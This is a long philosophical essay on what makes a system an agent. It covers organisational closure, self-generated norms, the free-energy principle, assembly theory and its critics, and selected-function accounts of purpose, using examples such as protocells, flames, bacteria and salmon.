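Hot gas in the open expands in every direction. In a cylinder with a piston, the same gas can turn a wheel. The cylinder is a constraint, and building it took work. *Life as Plasmas* (2026) credits Kauffman with the idea of a work-constraint cycle, in which constraints channel energy into work and the work renews the constraints. A car engine completes only half of this cycle, because it never builds cylinders. A cell completes the whole cycle, because its enzymes and membrane channel chemical energy, some of which goes into making more enzymes and membrane.

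Closure means that each constraint in a network depends on others that it helps to maintain. *Life as Plasmas* describes closure as the step "from a flame to a cell". Despite its name, organisational closure requires a system to exchange food and energy with its environment, as *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) emphasises.

Barandiaran illustrates closure with a protocell, a simple precursor of a living cell. It contains three chemicals, A, B and C, takes in food F and gives off waste W:

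A → B + W

B → C + M

C + F → 2A

If each reaction happens once, the net result is F → A + M + W, so one unit of food (F) becomes one more unit of A, a membrane molecule (M) and some waste (W). The reactions keep producing the membrane that holds them together.

A cell also has to keep achieving closure over time. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, point out that a part such as an enzyme acts on one timescale and decays on another. The cell must therefore replace the enzyme before it stops working.

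Closure excludes flames, since a flame does not make its wick, but the boundary is not perfectly sharp. Barandiaran adopts a definition of self-organisation in which a pattern produces at least one of the constraints that maintain it. Bénard cells and hurricanes meet that definition, but their molecules all contribute in much the same way, whereas the parts of a living cell do different jobs and produce one another. Barandiaran places some thunderstorms and chemical patterns between these two kinds of system.

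Organisms are not completely closed either. A patient with a pacemaker may depend on a part that her body did not make and cannot repair, but she is no less an agent. Closure is a major difference between a cell and a flame, but it would be a mistake to require an agent to make every part it needs.

### Where norms might come from

The protocell also shows how a standard of success could belong to a system itself. If B produces too little membrane, the protocell disintegrates. If the membrane lets food in too fast, the protocell bursts, and if it lets food in too slowly, the reactions run down. So there are right and wrong rates, and nobody had to choose them. A planet has no such standard, because it cannot fail to follow the law of gravity.

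A critic may reply that there is also a right amount of wax for a flame. Yet, as *Living systems* observes, people do not say that a candle flame consumes wax because it seeks to preserve itself. The protocell's division of labour partly answers this objection. One part can do its job badly while the others keep the protocell going, at least for a time. A flame can burn poorly or go out, but much less can go wrong in it than in a protocell.

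It is harder to show that ceasing to exist is a failure for something that cannot care whether it exists. We can infer from the chemistry what the protocell must do to last, but not that it ought to last. Defenders can reply that by "norm" they mean only that the protocell's own organisation determines which rates keep it in existence, whether or not anyone is watching. Those who think a norm requires somebody who cares will want to limit agency to conscious organisms, as *Biological Agency* does.

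### Why using energy is not enough

A system can have its own norms without acting on them. A cell may need a nutrient that diffuses through its membrane, but it does nothing to bring the nutrient in. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore require three conditions for agency: individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity. Diffusion lacks interactional asymmetry because the cell is not the active source of what happens. A gas in a container lacks even individuality, since only the container holds it together.

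On one account, a system is the active source of what it does when it supplies the energy for it. A cell spends energy when it pumps ions out through its membrane, but not when a current carries it along. Edge's *The Adjacent Possible* similarly defines an autonomous agent as a system that can reproduce itself and perform at least one thermodynamic work cycle.

The gliding bird is a counterexample, since the wind supplies nearly all the energy for its flight. The little energy it spends on tilting its wings doesn't set it apart, because a bird that shivers while the wind blows it off course also spends energy. The gliding bird differs in having control, since tilting its wings changes how the wind acts on it.

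López-Díaz and Gershenson describe a similar idea from the philosopher Mark Bickhard, who distinguishes systems that merely maintain themselves from systems that also switch between ways of doing so as conditions change. The second kind can make mistakes. If a chemist adds a substance that triggers a bacterium's sugar receptors but has no food value, the bacterium swims towards it and gains nothing, which is a mistake by the bacterium's own standard. A flame cannot make this kind of mistake because it has no alternative behaviours to switch between.

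However, not everything a self-maintaining system does is an action. An embryo repairs and maintains itself as it grows, and some biologists say it purposively controls its own development. Potter (2025), in *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, argues that the evidence does not support this claim when taken literally.

### Who draws the boundary?

The individuality condition raises the problem of where a system ends. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that agents cannot all get their boundaries in this way:

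1. Suppose that a system is an agent only if an observer draws its boundary.
2. The observer is also an agent, so the observer needs a boundary too.
3. A second observer must draw that boundary, and a third must draw the second observer's, without end.
4. So at least some agents must mark themselves off from their surroundings. A living cell does this by producing its own membrane.

The argument does not show that every agent must draw its own boundary, since people might draw their own boundaries and then those of robots. It also assumes that a boundary which depends on a choice needs an actual chooser. Abel and colleagues could reply that a frame is more like a system of map coordinates, which is available to anyone even if nobody is using it. On that reading there is no regress, though a boundary that a cell physically builds still seems a better candidate for an agent's boundary than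 an arbitrary one.

Barandiaran and colleagues combine these ideas by defining an agent as a network of processes in which each depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would tend to run down without the others. The network also depends on conditions in its environment and changes its interaction with that environment in ways that help maintain some of its processes.

López-Díaz and Gershenson consider accounts of this type too permissive, and a candle flame shows why. Burning requires vapour and air, and its heat maintains the supply of both. Each of these processes would run down without the others, so the flame seems to satisfy the first part of the definition. Whether it satisfies the rest depends on whether melting wax counts as the flame changing its interaction with its surroundings. Requiring the system to produce its own constraints would exclude the flame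 more clearly.

### The free-energy principle

The free-energy principle, which describes systems as reducing surprise, also starts from persistence. Anything that lasts spends most of its time in a limited range of states. A living person's temperature, for instance, is nearly always within a few degrees of 37 °C, so 20 °C would be very improbable. The principle calls such improbable states surprising, whether or not anyone feels surprise. It describes a lasting system as though it expected to be in its usual states and acted to fulfil that expectation.

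The theory also requires a boundary, which it defines as a Markov blanket, a set of variables that statistically separates the inside of a system from the outside. Someone who knows the blanket's state can learn nothing more about the inside by observing the outside. For a cell, the blanket might consist of the states of its receptors and pumps.

The same description also fits much simpler things, such as a pendulum that gets an occasional push but is within one degree of vertical 99% of the time. Its surprise is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01, within that range and −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, outside it. After each push, the pendulum swings back and its surprise falls, as if it were acting on an expectation of hanging straight.

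López-Díaz and Gershenson object that pendulums, power grids, candles and organisms may all fit descriptions of this kind. They add that a Markov blanket belongs to a statistical model and cannot explain why a cell has a membrane or how the membrane gets repaired. They would use these tools to describe an organism only after other evidence had shown that it maintains itself.

Supporters of the principle need not call a pendulum an agent. Beni and Friston, for example, require a system to reduce expected free energy, which involves comparing possible actions, and a pendulum doesn't do this. But this requirement distinguishes agents by their comparison of actions rather than by their persistence. The forecasting thermostat also compares actions, and it would last just as long if it didn't.

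### From autonomy to open-endedness

López-Díaz and Gershenson separate four conditions that other authors often run together.

| Condition | What it requires | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Renewing its own constraints while exchanging matter and energy | A flame |
| Goal-directedness | Tending towards states that keep it viable | A thermostat with a target that somebody chose |
| Agency | Using anticipation that it produces itself to change how it deals with its surroundings | Fixed feedback |
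| Open-endedness | Changing what it can sense, what it can do or what counts as success | Adjusting settings within a fixed range |

Their "goal-directedness" is narrower than the usual sense, because reaching a target by varied routes is not enough. Their "agency" requires anticipation, but a weaker sort than Davoody Beni's. A system's own organisation, shaped by its past, only has to influence how it prepares for what may come. The system need not model actions it never takes. *E. coli* might meet this condition when warmth leads it to prepare for a loss of oxygen.

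Systems need not meet the four conditions in order. A virus, for example, can take part in evolution, but it is not autonomous because it cannot renew the parts it needs outside a host cell.

To test for closure, López-Díaz and Gershenson propose a procedure in six steps. An experimenter could apply it to a pump in a bacterium's membrane:

1. Say what needs explaining, such as how the cell keeps its salt level steady for an hour, and where the cell's boundary lies.
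2. Identify the constraints. The pump moves ions quickly but lasts much longer than any single movement.
3. Draw a diagram of which processes make, repair or adjust which others, and mark anything that comes from outside.
4. Disable the pump and see whether the salt level changes as the diagram predicts. Check that general damage to the cell does not explain the result.
5. See whether the cell repairs or replaces the pump without help.
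6. Repeat the analysis with other reasonable boundaries and timescales.

If the experimenter has to supply new pumps, the claim that the cell maintains itself is weaker. The outcome is a profile of the evidence rather than a yes or no.

They also propose several measurements. The semantic closure index concerns "interpreters", the parts that link a signal to its effect, as a receptor does. It measures how far a system makes its own:

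SCI = Σ WᵢPᵢQᵢ / Σ Wᵢ

Wᵢ is the importance of interpreter i for keeping the system viable. Pᵢ is 1 if processes inside the system maintain that interpreter and 0 otherwise. Qᵢ is 1 if disturbing the interpreter disrupts the link between sensing and acting, and 0 otherwise. A robot might have two working sensors, one metal with a weight of 0.6 and one living tissue with a weight of 0.4. If the robot can regrow only the tissue, its score is 0.4.

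The proposed test for anticipation uses two numbers. The first is how much certain internal variables improve predictions of whether the system will remain viable. The second is how much more disrupting those variables harms the system's later actions than equally damaging interference elsewhere does. Both must be substantial, because a variable could improve prediction without causing anything, or affect behaviour as part of ordinary feedback.

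Other measures cover how well sensing and acting predict each other, how often a system acquires new ways of dealing with its surroundings, whether it keeps producing novelty, and how efficiently it learns while staying viable. López-Díaz and Gershenson warn against relying on any one of these, since an engineered control system could score well on the link between sensing and acting.

The theory could fail some of its own tests. Chemists have made polymer bubbles that grow and multiply, and López-Díaz and Gershenson expect the bubbles to show little anticipation. If they scored as strong agents, the measures would be too permissive. It would also count against the theory if supposed agents only adjusted settings within fixed links between sensing and acting.

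So far these are only expectations. Researchers must also choose the boundary, the timescale and the weights, so the problem of frames remains. But once they have chosen, an experiment can show that a system does not renew its own parts, however lifelike its behaviour.

### Four systems compared

The table applies the successive requirements to four systems. One is an ordinary robot that drives to a charging station when its battery runs low.

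| Requirement | Candle flame | Moving oil droplet | Bacterium | Self-recharging robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasts for a time | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Its activity helps to keep it in being | Yes | No | Yes | Only keeps it running |
| Falls apart if it stops working | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Makes or repairs its own constraints | Hardly | No | Yes | No |
| Has norms of its own | Doubtful | No | Yes | No |
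| Regulates its exchange with its surroundings by those norms | No | No | Yes | No, it follows a designer's norm |

The droplet does less to maintain itself than the flame, although it looks more like an animal. Surface tension holds it together whether or not it moves, and Scandola and colleagues' droplets remained in the dish after they had stopped moving. Some droplets move by dissolving, so moving shortens their existence.

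The robot is a more difficult case because it regulates its energy supply. If it fails to reach the charger, it stops, but unlike a starved animal, it could run again if someone plugged it in a year later. It needs charge to operate but not to hold its parts together, and engineers chose the battery level at which it returns to the charger.

One can object that this distinction depends on what is supposed to persist. If it is the running of the robot's program, the robot does keep that going by recharging. Barandiaran and colleagues allow agents whose processes are not metabolic, so they cannot dismiss this objection just because the robot isn't alive. They can still point out that the running program does not make or repair the battery, the motors or the charging station.

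A robot that made and repaired its own parts would be a different case. López-Díaz and Gershenson would count a synthetic system as an agent if it renewed its own constraints, had its own norms and anticipated in the required way, whereas *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* denies that algorithmic systems can be proper agents.

### Goals other than staying alive

The main objection to these accounts is that staying alive is only one goal among many. People also compose music and climb dangerous mountains. If agents act to maintain themselves, a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends is apparently not acting as an agent, even though the action is clearly his own.

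Barandiaran and colleagues' definition is open to this objection because it requires that a change in behaviour help maintain some of the system's processes. An unsuccessful search for food seems to fail that test. Babcock and McShea raise the case of a bacterium swimming where there is no food gradient to follow. They think an account based on self-maintenance would probably not count this behaviour as agential. They themselves consider the bacterium fully an agent, even though it eventually starves.

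A bacterium that swims without finding food is a fairly easy case for an account based on norms. Swimming is how bacteria come across food, so it tends to help them even though some attempts fail. A norm-based account should allow for such failures, since a standard that nothing could fail to meet would not be a standard. But this does not explain the case of a soldier who succeeds in what he sets out to do and dies.

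One reply is that what makes something an agent can differ from what its actions are for. A newspaper must pay its bills to exist, but most of its articles have other aims, and its editor may publish one knowing that it will ruin the paper. Similarly, an agent might have to be a self-maintaining system without making survival the aim of everything it does. This fits ordinary human life well, but it weakens the case against counting the chess program as an agent. If a goal need not concern survival, defenders of the self-maintenance criterion must explain why only a self-maintaining system can have one.

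Another reply, from Barandiaran and colleagues, is that habits, ways of life and social identities, like bodies, sustain themselves, and each can bring its own norms. A person who breaks a promise may be in perfect health but no longer be the reliable friend she took herself to be. They add that an agent may respond to a tension or imbalance that does not directly threaten its existence.

This explains promises better than it explains the soldier. His death ends his social identity as well as his body, unless what survives is his reputation or his group. If the norm comes from the group's survival, the group begins to look like the agent. Habits are also a problem, because smoking can sustain itself at the expense of the smoker's body. The definition allows both the habit and the body to count as self-sustaining systems, but does not determine which of them is acting when the smoker lights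 a cigarette.

A reply about cells can draw on Potter and Mitchell. Most cells in an animal cannot leave descendants directly, but they share their genes with the cells that produce eggs and sperm, so natural selection shapes them to serve the whole body. A neutrophil that dies fighting an infection helps maintain the organism, which is the agent. Something similar may be true of a worker bee that dies defending its colony.

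For whole organisms, though, this reply replaces survival with reproduction. Many Pacific salmon swim upriver, spawn and die soon afterwards. The journey does not help the salmon maintain itself, and it makes the journey because of what its ancestors did.

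## Causal history as a measurable property of objects

The salmon's journey makes sense only in light of its ancestors, so perhaps agents differ from imitations in their past. Nobody observed most of that past, and often the only evidence left is the object itself. Assembly theory is an attempt to infer from an object's structure how much history it must have. The chemist Leroy Cronin and the physicist Sara Walker developed it with colleagues, originally as a way to detect life on other planets.

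Cronin and Walker (2026), in *The Physics of Causation*, return to William Paley's question of how someone who finds a watch could tell it had a designer. Paley's answer was God, and theirs is evolution and other kinds of selection. Their main example is Taxol, a cancer drug found in the bark of the Pacific yew. A gram of bark contains about 10¹⁶ Taxol molecules, each with the same 113 atoms in the same arrangement. Cronin and Walker estimate that about 10¹⁰⁰ molecules of roughly this size or smaller are possible. The observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so most of these molecules will never exist, yet the yew makes Taxol repeatedly.

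### Counting steps and copies

The assembly index of an object is the smallest number of joining steps that will build it from basic parts. Each step joins two pieces, and any piece from an earlier step is available again at no extra cost. Two strings of six letters show the difference this makes:

| Step | Building ABABAB | Building ABCDEF |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A + B | A + B |
| 2 | AB + AB | AB + C |
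| 3 | ABAB + AB | ABC + D |
| 4 | | ABCD + E |
| 5 | | ABCDE + F |

The string ABABAB has an assembly index of 3, meaning that building it takes at least three joining steps, because AB can be reused once it is made. ABCDEF has an index of 5 because none of its parts repeat. A string of sixteen A's has an index of only 4, since each step can double its length. For molecules, the basic parts are chemical bonds, and Taxol has an index of 23.

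A high index is not enough to show that anything other than chance was at work. Somebody who shakes a bag of letters and pours them out in a line will get a string with a high index, but will almost certainly never get the same string again. Sharma, Czégel and colleagues (2023), in *Assembly theory explains and quantifies selection and evolution*, therefore combine the index with the copy number, which is how many identical copies of the object there are. For a collection of N objects in total, they define its "assembly" as

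A = Σ e^(aᵢ) (nᵢ − 1) / N

where aᵢ is the assembly index of the i-th kind of object and nᵢ is its copy number. Suppose that a box contains 100 strings. If they are all different, A is zero, however long they are. If 50 of them are ABABAB and the rest are all different, A is e³ × 49/100, or about 9.8. With 50 copies of ABCDEF instead, it is e⁵ × 49/100, or about 73. One more step therefore adds about as much as having 2.7 times as many copies.

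Cronin and Walker now use nᵢ in place of nᵢ − 1, leave out objects that occur only once, and multiply the result by a constant. They derive the exponential from the assumption that selection works on an unlimited range of possibilities. So the weight the equation gives each step comes from the theory, not from a measurement.

### From many copies to selection

The argument that links these numbers to history runs as follows:

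1. Every joining step opens up new combinations, so the number of possible objects grows enormously with the number of steps.
2. The amount of material is finite. If nothing favours some combinations over others, the material spreads over all of them, and each complex object has few copies or none.
3. If a complex object nevertheless has many copies, something must favour the steps that lead to it.
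4. Whatever this is must last long enough to do so repeatedly, as the genes and enzymes of a yew tree do. In this sense it works as a memory.

Cronin and Walker turn the second step into a formula. If each object can become b new ones at every step, the expected number of copies of an object after d steps is

n(d) = N / (1 + b)^(d + 1)

In a sample of 10²⁰ molecules with b = 12, an object that needs 13 steps should have about 25,000 copies, and one that needs 14 steps about 2,000. A mass spectrometer, which identifies molecules by weighing them and their fragments, needs about 10,000 copies to detect a molecule. So without selection it should find nothing with an index above 13. The same formula gives a limit of roughly 70 for a single copy anywhere in the observable universe.

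Experiments had already found a limit of about 13, and Cronin and Walker chose b = 12 to match it, so the match does not confirm the formula. The formula also treats all combinations as equally likely, whereas in real chemistry some are much more likely than others. *Identifying molecules as biosignatures with assembly theory and mass spectrometry* (Marshall, Mathis and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier simulation in which the likelihood of different steps varied by a factor of up to 10,000. Even then, molecules with an index between 15 and 20 had only about a one in 10²³ chance of forming. But the simulation assigned these likelihoods at random. A mineral surface that consistently favoured one series of reactions could produce molecules with a higher index.

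Cronin and Walker would also count such a consistent preference as selection, because they define selection as reducing a set of options to those that persist. They say that selection in this sense must have occurred before life existed. So the argument shows only that an object above the limit is a product of selection, which is weaker than their prediction that it is alive or a product of life. Only experiments can show whether selection can produce such objects without life.

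### Whisky, coal and a meteorite

Marshall and colleagues tested the prediction in the laboratory. A mass spectrometer can break up a molecule and display the fragments as a series of peaks. A molecule with little repetition should break into many different fragments and so produce many peaks. The researchers calculated the index for more than 100 known molecules and found a correlation of 0.89 with the number of peaks. This let them estimate the index of an unknown molecule by counting its peaks.

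The researchers then analysed mixtures from biological sources, including bacteria, yeast, seawater, home-brewed beer and Scotch whisky. Other samples came from minerals such as quartz and granite, and from experiments that imitate early Earth chemistry, one of which passes electric sparks through simple gases. They also tested coal and burnt yeast. For each mixture, they broke up the 15 most abundant molecules within a certain mass range and estimated their indices.

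Only samples from living things gave values above about 15. Some whisky samples were below that, so a low value does not rule out life. Living things also make many simple molecules, such as carbon dioxide.

The researchers analysed some samples without knowing their origin, including a piece of the Murchison meteorite, sediment from a bay, and biological material about 30,000 and 14 million years old. The meteorite gave no high values, although it is rich in carbon compounds. The method failed to detect biological molecules in the bay sediment but found them in the 14-million-year-old material. It is therefore useful for finding traces of extinct life, but a high value does not show that anything in the sample is still alive.

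The threshold is based on the samples tested so far, and one non-living sample with a higher value would refute it. The estimates also depend on the equipment. In *Molecular assembly as a universal biosignature measurable by mass spectrometry*, Rutter, Sharma and colleagues (2026) use machine learning to infer the index without knowing a molecule's structure, and recommend careful calibration and standard instrument settings for space missions.

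### A possible history or the actual one?

*The Physics of Causation* goes beyond detecting life and argues that a complex object cannot simply appear, because its parts must come together through a series of causal steps. Cronin and Walker consider these steps part of what the object is, and the assembly index as much a property of a molecule as its charge. They define a cause as any structure that appears on a shortest path to the object.

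This is an unusual idea of a cause, because the shortest path may not be the one that produced the object. Yew trees and chemists make Taxol by different routes, but its index is 23 either way. Cronin and Walker themselves describe the index as independent of how the object was formed.

The shortest way to build the string ABABAB goes through AB and ABAB. But somebody could also join B and A, add letters to the right to get BAB, BABA and BABAB, and then put an A in front. This takes five steps and never produces AB or ABAB as a separate piece. AB is still a cause of the finished string by Cronin and Walker's definition, but not by the usual test of intervention, because removing every separate AB would have made no difference.

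Cronin and Walker can reply that they deliberately depart from definitions based on intervention, and that they count such pieces as "virtual objects", which need not exist separately. This makes their definition consistent, but the index then gives only a minimum number of steps. Anything that built ABABAB must have taken at least three steps, but the index does not identify which steps were taken or in what order.

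### Is it just compression?

Hector Zenil and colleagues argue that the assembly index duplicates measures computer scientists already had. According to *Assembly Theory is an approximation to algorithmic complexity based on LZ compression* (2024), the index is a version of Lempel–Ziv (LZ) compression, which shortens a file by replacing repeated passages with references to earlier ones. *Assembly Theory Reduced to Shannon Entropy and Rendered Redundant* (2024) adds that simple statistics perform as well as the theory or better. One is Shannon entropy, which can be calculated from how often each symbol occurs.

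*Assembly theory and its relationship with computational complexity*, a reply defending the theory, gives counterexamples in which the assembly index differs from letter entropy and from a common LZ method. The strings zbzbzc and zzzbbc contain the same letters equally often, so they have the same letter entropy, but their assembly indices are 4 and 5. In ten steps, the LZ method can cover a run of at most 55 identical letters, whereas ten joining steps can build a run of 1,024.

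The reply also explains why the theory counts joining steps rather than measuring the length of a computer program. A short program can calculate the first 100 digits of the number e, so a polymer (a long chain molecule) whose units spell out those digits is simple by the standard of program length. But before life there were no computers to run the program, and the polymer would have been about as hard to form as a random one of the same length.

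These examples show that the index is a distinct quantity, but not that it detects life better than the alternatives. Mercury and infrared thermometers also work differently, yet both can detect a fever. To answer Zenil and colleagues fully, defenders of the theory would need samples that the index classifies correctly but simpler statistics misclassify. Still, many copies of an object that scores high on a compression measure could also be evidence of selection, provided that only selection produces them. So the critics could be right about the mathematics without refuting the argument from many copies.

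In *Assembly Theory*, Jaeger (2024) argues that the theory has merit but is much less novel than claimed, and that it offers no new explanation of evolution or natural selection.

### Complicated minerals

Hazen, Burns and colleagues (2024) present a more direct challenge in *Molecular assembly indices of mineral heteropolyanions*. Heteropolyanions are charged clusters of atoms, held together largely by bonds with oxygen, that can form in water and later become part of a crystal. Hazen and colleagues calculated the index of several clusters by two published methods. The method behind the threshold of 15 gives an upper estimate, and the stricter method usually gives a somewhat lower number. Clusters in the rare minerals ewingite and ilmajokite scored 20 and 21 by the first method, and 18 by the stricter one. If these clusters form without life, an index above 15 is not a sure sign of life.

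Walker, Mathis and colleagues (2024), in *Experimentally measured assembly indices are required to determine the threshold for life*, reply that nobody has measured these values. They say that such clusters keep changing into one another in solution, so counting identical copies is probably impossible. They add that the threshold of 15 applies only to organic molecules with covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons, and that minerals should have their own threshold.

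Hazen and colleagues answered in *Reply to ‘Experimental measurement of assembly indices are required’* (2024) that the clusters are stable enough to study in solution. The minerals form crystals up to a millimetre across, which suggests that the solution they grew from contained at least a billion copies of the cluster. The bonds are also mostly covalent. If the theory covers only organic molecules, it cannot be the sole basis of a test for unfamiliar kinds of life.

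Life may still have played an indirect part. Ewingite forms in oxygen-rich conditions, and Earth's oxygen comes from photosynthesis. Hazen and colleagues first presented ilmajokite as forming without any influence from life, but in their reply they accept that their earlier work described it, too, as "biologically mediated". They point out that microbes did not build the clusters, and that a lifeless planet with enough oxygen could produce them. This is plausible, but no one has found such a planet.

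Both sides expect non-living chemistry to have some limit, and Hazen and colleagues suggest that it is below 25 for these clusters. Separate thresholds for different materials would reconcile the theory with the minerals but make it harder to apply, because researchers would have to examine many examples of known origin before using it on a new kind of object. *Metrology of Complexity* (2026) still describes minerals as a frontier. A threshold for screwdrivers or computer programs would require similar work, starting with a decision about what counts as a basic part. *Assembly Spaces* (Siebert, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) has since given a general definition that covers different materials, along with faster ways to approximate the index.

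### Products of agents

Even a perfect measure of an object's causal history would not pick out agents. *Investigating and Quantifying Molecular Complexity Using Assembly Theory and Spectroscopy* describes many drugs as "technosignatures" because they would not exist without human technology. A packet of tablets may contain an enormous number of copies of a complex molecule, but none of these molecules does anything on its own behalf. Similarly, a thousand identical screwdrivers found on Mars would be excellent evidence that somebody had made them, but would give no reason to think that the screwdrivers were agents.

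Cronin and Walker point out that a pencil is small and easy to hold but depends on an industry that spans continents. They also say that the probability of forming a ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, is a fact about the cell, not the ribosome. By the same reasoning, the complexity of a drug is evidence about the chemists who developed it.

*Which Structures Carry Information?* (2024) observes that high assembly can be evidence of selection and memory without identifying which structures in an object's past stored or copied the information. That past may not include an agent at all. Natural selection, which has no goals, produced the yew's ability to make Taxol. The astronaut can infer a maker only because nobody knows of any other way a screwdriver could come to exist.

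The measure also works poorly for agents themselves. No two cats are exactly alike, so each has a copy number of 1 and adds nothing to A. One could treat all cats as copies by ignoring their differences, or count only the molecules inside them. But a cat that has just died contains nearly all the molecules it had a minute earlier. It has lost the activity by which it kept itself alive, and a count of steps and copies does not include that activity.

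### Technology in life's lineage

In the essay *AI Is Life* (2023), Walker defines "life" as everything that only evolution and selection can produce, and being "alive" as actively carrying on evolution and selection. Her own example is a dead cat, which is life but not alive. The same is true of pencils and satellites, and the essay's title extends the term "life" to artificial intelligence. ChatGPT could not exist without human language, just as ravens could not exist without the evolution of feathers, and Walker traces both back to the origin of life about 3.8 billion years ago.

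She argues that definitions of life have failed because they concentrate on individuals. If life must reproduce or sustain itself unaided, viruses and parasites are excluded. If it only has to consume energy, fire is included. If it has to evolve, no individual qualifies, since only populations evolve. She proposes calling whole lineages alive rather than individuals.

Placing technology in life's lineage is a reasonable way to describe where it comes from, and it corrects the idea that machines stand outside the history of life. But belonging to that lineage does not show that something is an agent. A raven, one of its fallen feathers and a pencil all belong to the lineage, and only the raven looks for food. ChatGPT's place in it therefore leaves open whether ChatGPT is an agent, and so does the essay's title.

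Walker's notion of being alive comes closer to agency, but does not match it. A mule is nearly always sterile, so it does not continue its lineage, but it still walks to the river when thirsty. Walker could reply that choosing is a kind of selection, since she describes human design as a more directed form of the selection that shaped ravens. The mule would then count as alive because it selects a path to the river. But then its choice of path would make it an agent, and its ancestry would only explain how it became able to choose.

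A long history could still be necessary for agency. Something that senses its surroundings and acts on them usually needs many parts in the right arrangement, which chance is unlikely to provide. Potter and Mitchell include a system's past among their criteria, and Cronin and Walker expect the potential for agency in objects far above the threshold. Requiring a long history would exclude rocks and hurricanes, but it would do little to exclude thermostats or chess programs, which share the long history of the people who made them. The same is true of any imitation that somebody builds on purpose, and these are often the most convincing.

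Counting steps also leaves out why selection favoured an object. Sharma and colleagues state that they do not model the differences in function that selection might act on. A corkscrew and a brooch could take the same number of steps to make, but people kept making corkscrews because they open bottles and brooches because they look nice. Philosophers use the term "selected function" for what things of a kind did in the past that explains why there are still things of that kind. An object's selected function is also part of its causal history, but it cannot be recovered from the assembly index.

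## Causal history as the source of a system's purposes

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound. Doctors find the sound useful, but the heart's purpose is to pump blood. A plausible reason is that animals have hearts today because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood, while the sound did not affect whether those ancestors survived. Pumping is therefore the heart's selected function, and the sound is a side effect.

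Some philosophers think that purposes come from a history of selection. On their view, a bacterium swims in order to find food because swimming found food for its ancestors, which is why bacteria still swim. An oil droplet has no such history, so on this view it isn't looking for anything.

### What a part is for

The philosopher Larry Wright developed this idea in the 1970s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, he held that the function of X is Z if two conditions hold:

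1. Z is a result of X's being there.
2. X is there because it does Z.

This definition is too broad. Suppose a man grips an electrified pole and the current stops him from letting go. His grip lets the current flow, and he keeps gripping because the current flows, so by the definition his grip has the function of conducting electricity. Wright later accepted the criticism and required the result to be a benefit, which for living things means an adaptive benefit.

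Other philosophers define function in terms of natural selection. For Karen Neander, a part's function is what earlier parts of the same type did that helped the organism's ancestors survive and reproduce, and so led selection to favour the genes for that part. This definition allows for malfunction. A gland that cannot secrete its hormone still has the function of secreting it, because earlier glands of that type did so. If its function were only what it does now, it could not malfunction. Saying that the gland "should" secrete the hormone only compares it with its predecessors and makes no moral demand.

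The relevant history can be recent. Penguins' flippers descend from wings that selection once favoured for flight, but they are no longer for flying. The history also doesn't have to be evolutionary. The philosopher Fred Dretske appealed to conditioning, in which an animal repeats a behaviour because it was rewarded before.

### From functions to agency

An eye is more than something that focuses light, according to Millikan (2014), in *On Swampkinds*. An organ that focused light for no purpose would not be an eye, and in the same way an activity with no purpose would not be thinking. Millikan's conclusion is about thought, but one can build a similar argument about agency:

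1. An agent acts for goals, so its actions must be able to fail by a standard of its own.
2. What a system does now cannot set this standard, because its failures are also things that it does.
3. Past selection can set it. If swimming persists among bacteria because it led to food, a swim that finds no food has failed.
4. The only other possible source is the interests of a designer or an observer, and a standard from that source would not be the system's own.
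5. So a system is an agent only if a history of selection has given its behaviour a purpose.

The fourth premise is the most doubtful. Accounts based on self-maintenance offer another source of purposes, since a cell must do certain things to stay in existence whatever its ancestors did. The conclusion also states only a necessary condition for agency, since a heart has a selected function but is not an agent. Potter and Mitchell would add that the purposes must belong to the whole organism, because selection acts on the organism's survival and reproduction.

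The argument from causal history works well for the salmon that swims upriver to spawn and die. Salmon still exist because earlier salmon made this journey, so the journey has a purpose and the salmon achieves it. The soldier who throws himself on a grenade is harder to explain, because he wants to save his friends, regardless of how his ancestors' brains benefited them.

*Purposes, Parts, and Persons* (Smith, 2020) offers a different way to treat the soldier. Smith rejects Millikan's claim that there is no theoretically interesting line between biological purposes and the purposes people have in mind. The argument uses biologists' distinction between proximate explanations, which describe how something works now, and ultimate explanations, which describe why it evolved. A person's intentions are purposeful in the proximate sense, while the brain mechanisms behind them are purposeful in the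 ultimate sense. Applied to the soldier, this would mean that his evolutionary history explains why he can form intentions at all, but that his intention, not that history, gives his action its purpose.

Some biologists would rather not speak of purposes at all. Svensson (2026), in *Why agency and natural purpose should be kept out of evolutionary biology*, argues that neither concept belongs in the modern science. Defenders of selected functions can reply that their account refers only to past causes and effects and implies no higher purpose. But if a claim about purpose is just a claim about the past, it is less obvious why it should decide whether something is an agent now.

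### How the past gives signals a meaning

Potter and Mitchell try to explain why the past matters to present behaviour by distinguishing two kinds of cause. When sugar binds to a bacterium's receptor and the bacterium swims towards it, the sugar is the triggering cause. The structuring cause is whatever set the bacterium up to respond this way, in this case natural selection, since bacteria that moved towards sugar left more descendants.

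Potter and Mitchell hold that this history gives the signal its meaning. The sugar means something good to the bacterium because approaching it was adaptive in the past, and a poison means something bad because moving away from it was adaptive.

The pattern of brain activity that comes to stand for something is often arbitrary, just as a red flag could have meant safety. The pattern's physical properties alone therefore do not explain its effect. Other neurons respond to it as they do because of evolution and what the animal has learned. For instance, when an action turns out well, the animal becomes more likely to repeat it. Potter and Mitchell conclude that such a system acts for its own reasons, whether or not it is conscious of them. Their argument could apply to anything, living or not, that is driven by information and has been shaped by an evolution-like process that favours persistence.

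A critic can accept both kinds of cause and still deny that the structuring cause is part of agency. The past produced the bacterium's receptors and motor, but only those parts, as they are now, make it swim. A bacterium that acquired the same parts by accident would swim the same way. Potter and Mitchell answer that a description of the present explains how the bacterium behaves but not why it is set up to behave that way. This is true, but a full explanation of an action may include things that are not needed for it to be an action, just as a full explanation of why somebody speaks French includes the history of the Roman Empire.

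### Which goal did selection favour?

Past selection does not always settle what a behaviour is for. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that align them with the Earth's magnetic field and guide them down to low-oxygen mud, where they thrive. An experimenter with a bar magnet can lead them upwards to their deaths. The bacteria have made a mistake if their magnets are for finding low-oxygen mud, but not if they are for following the local magnetic field.

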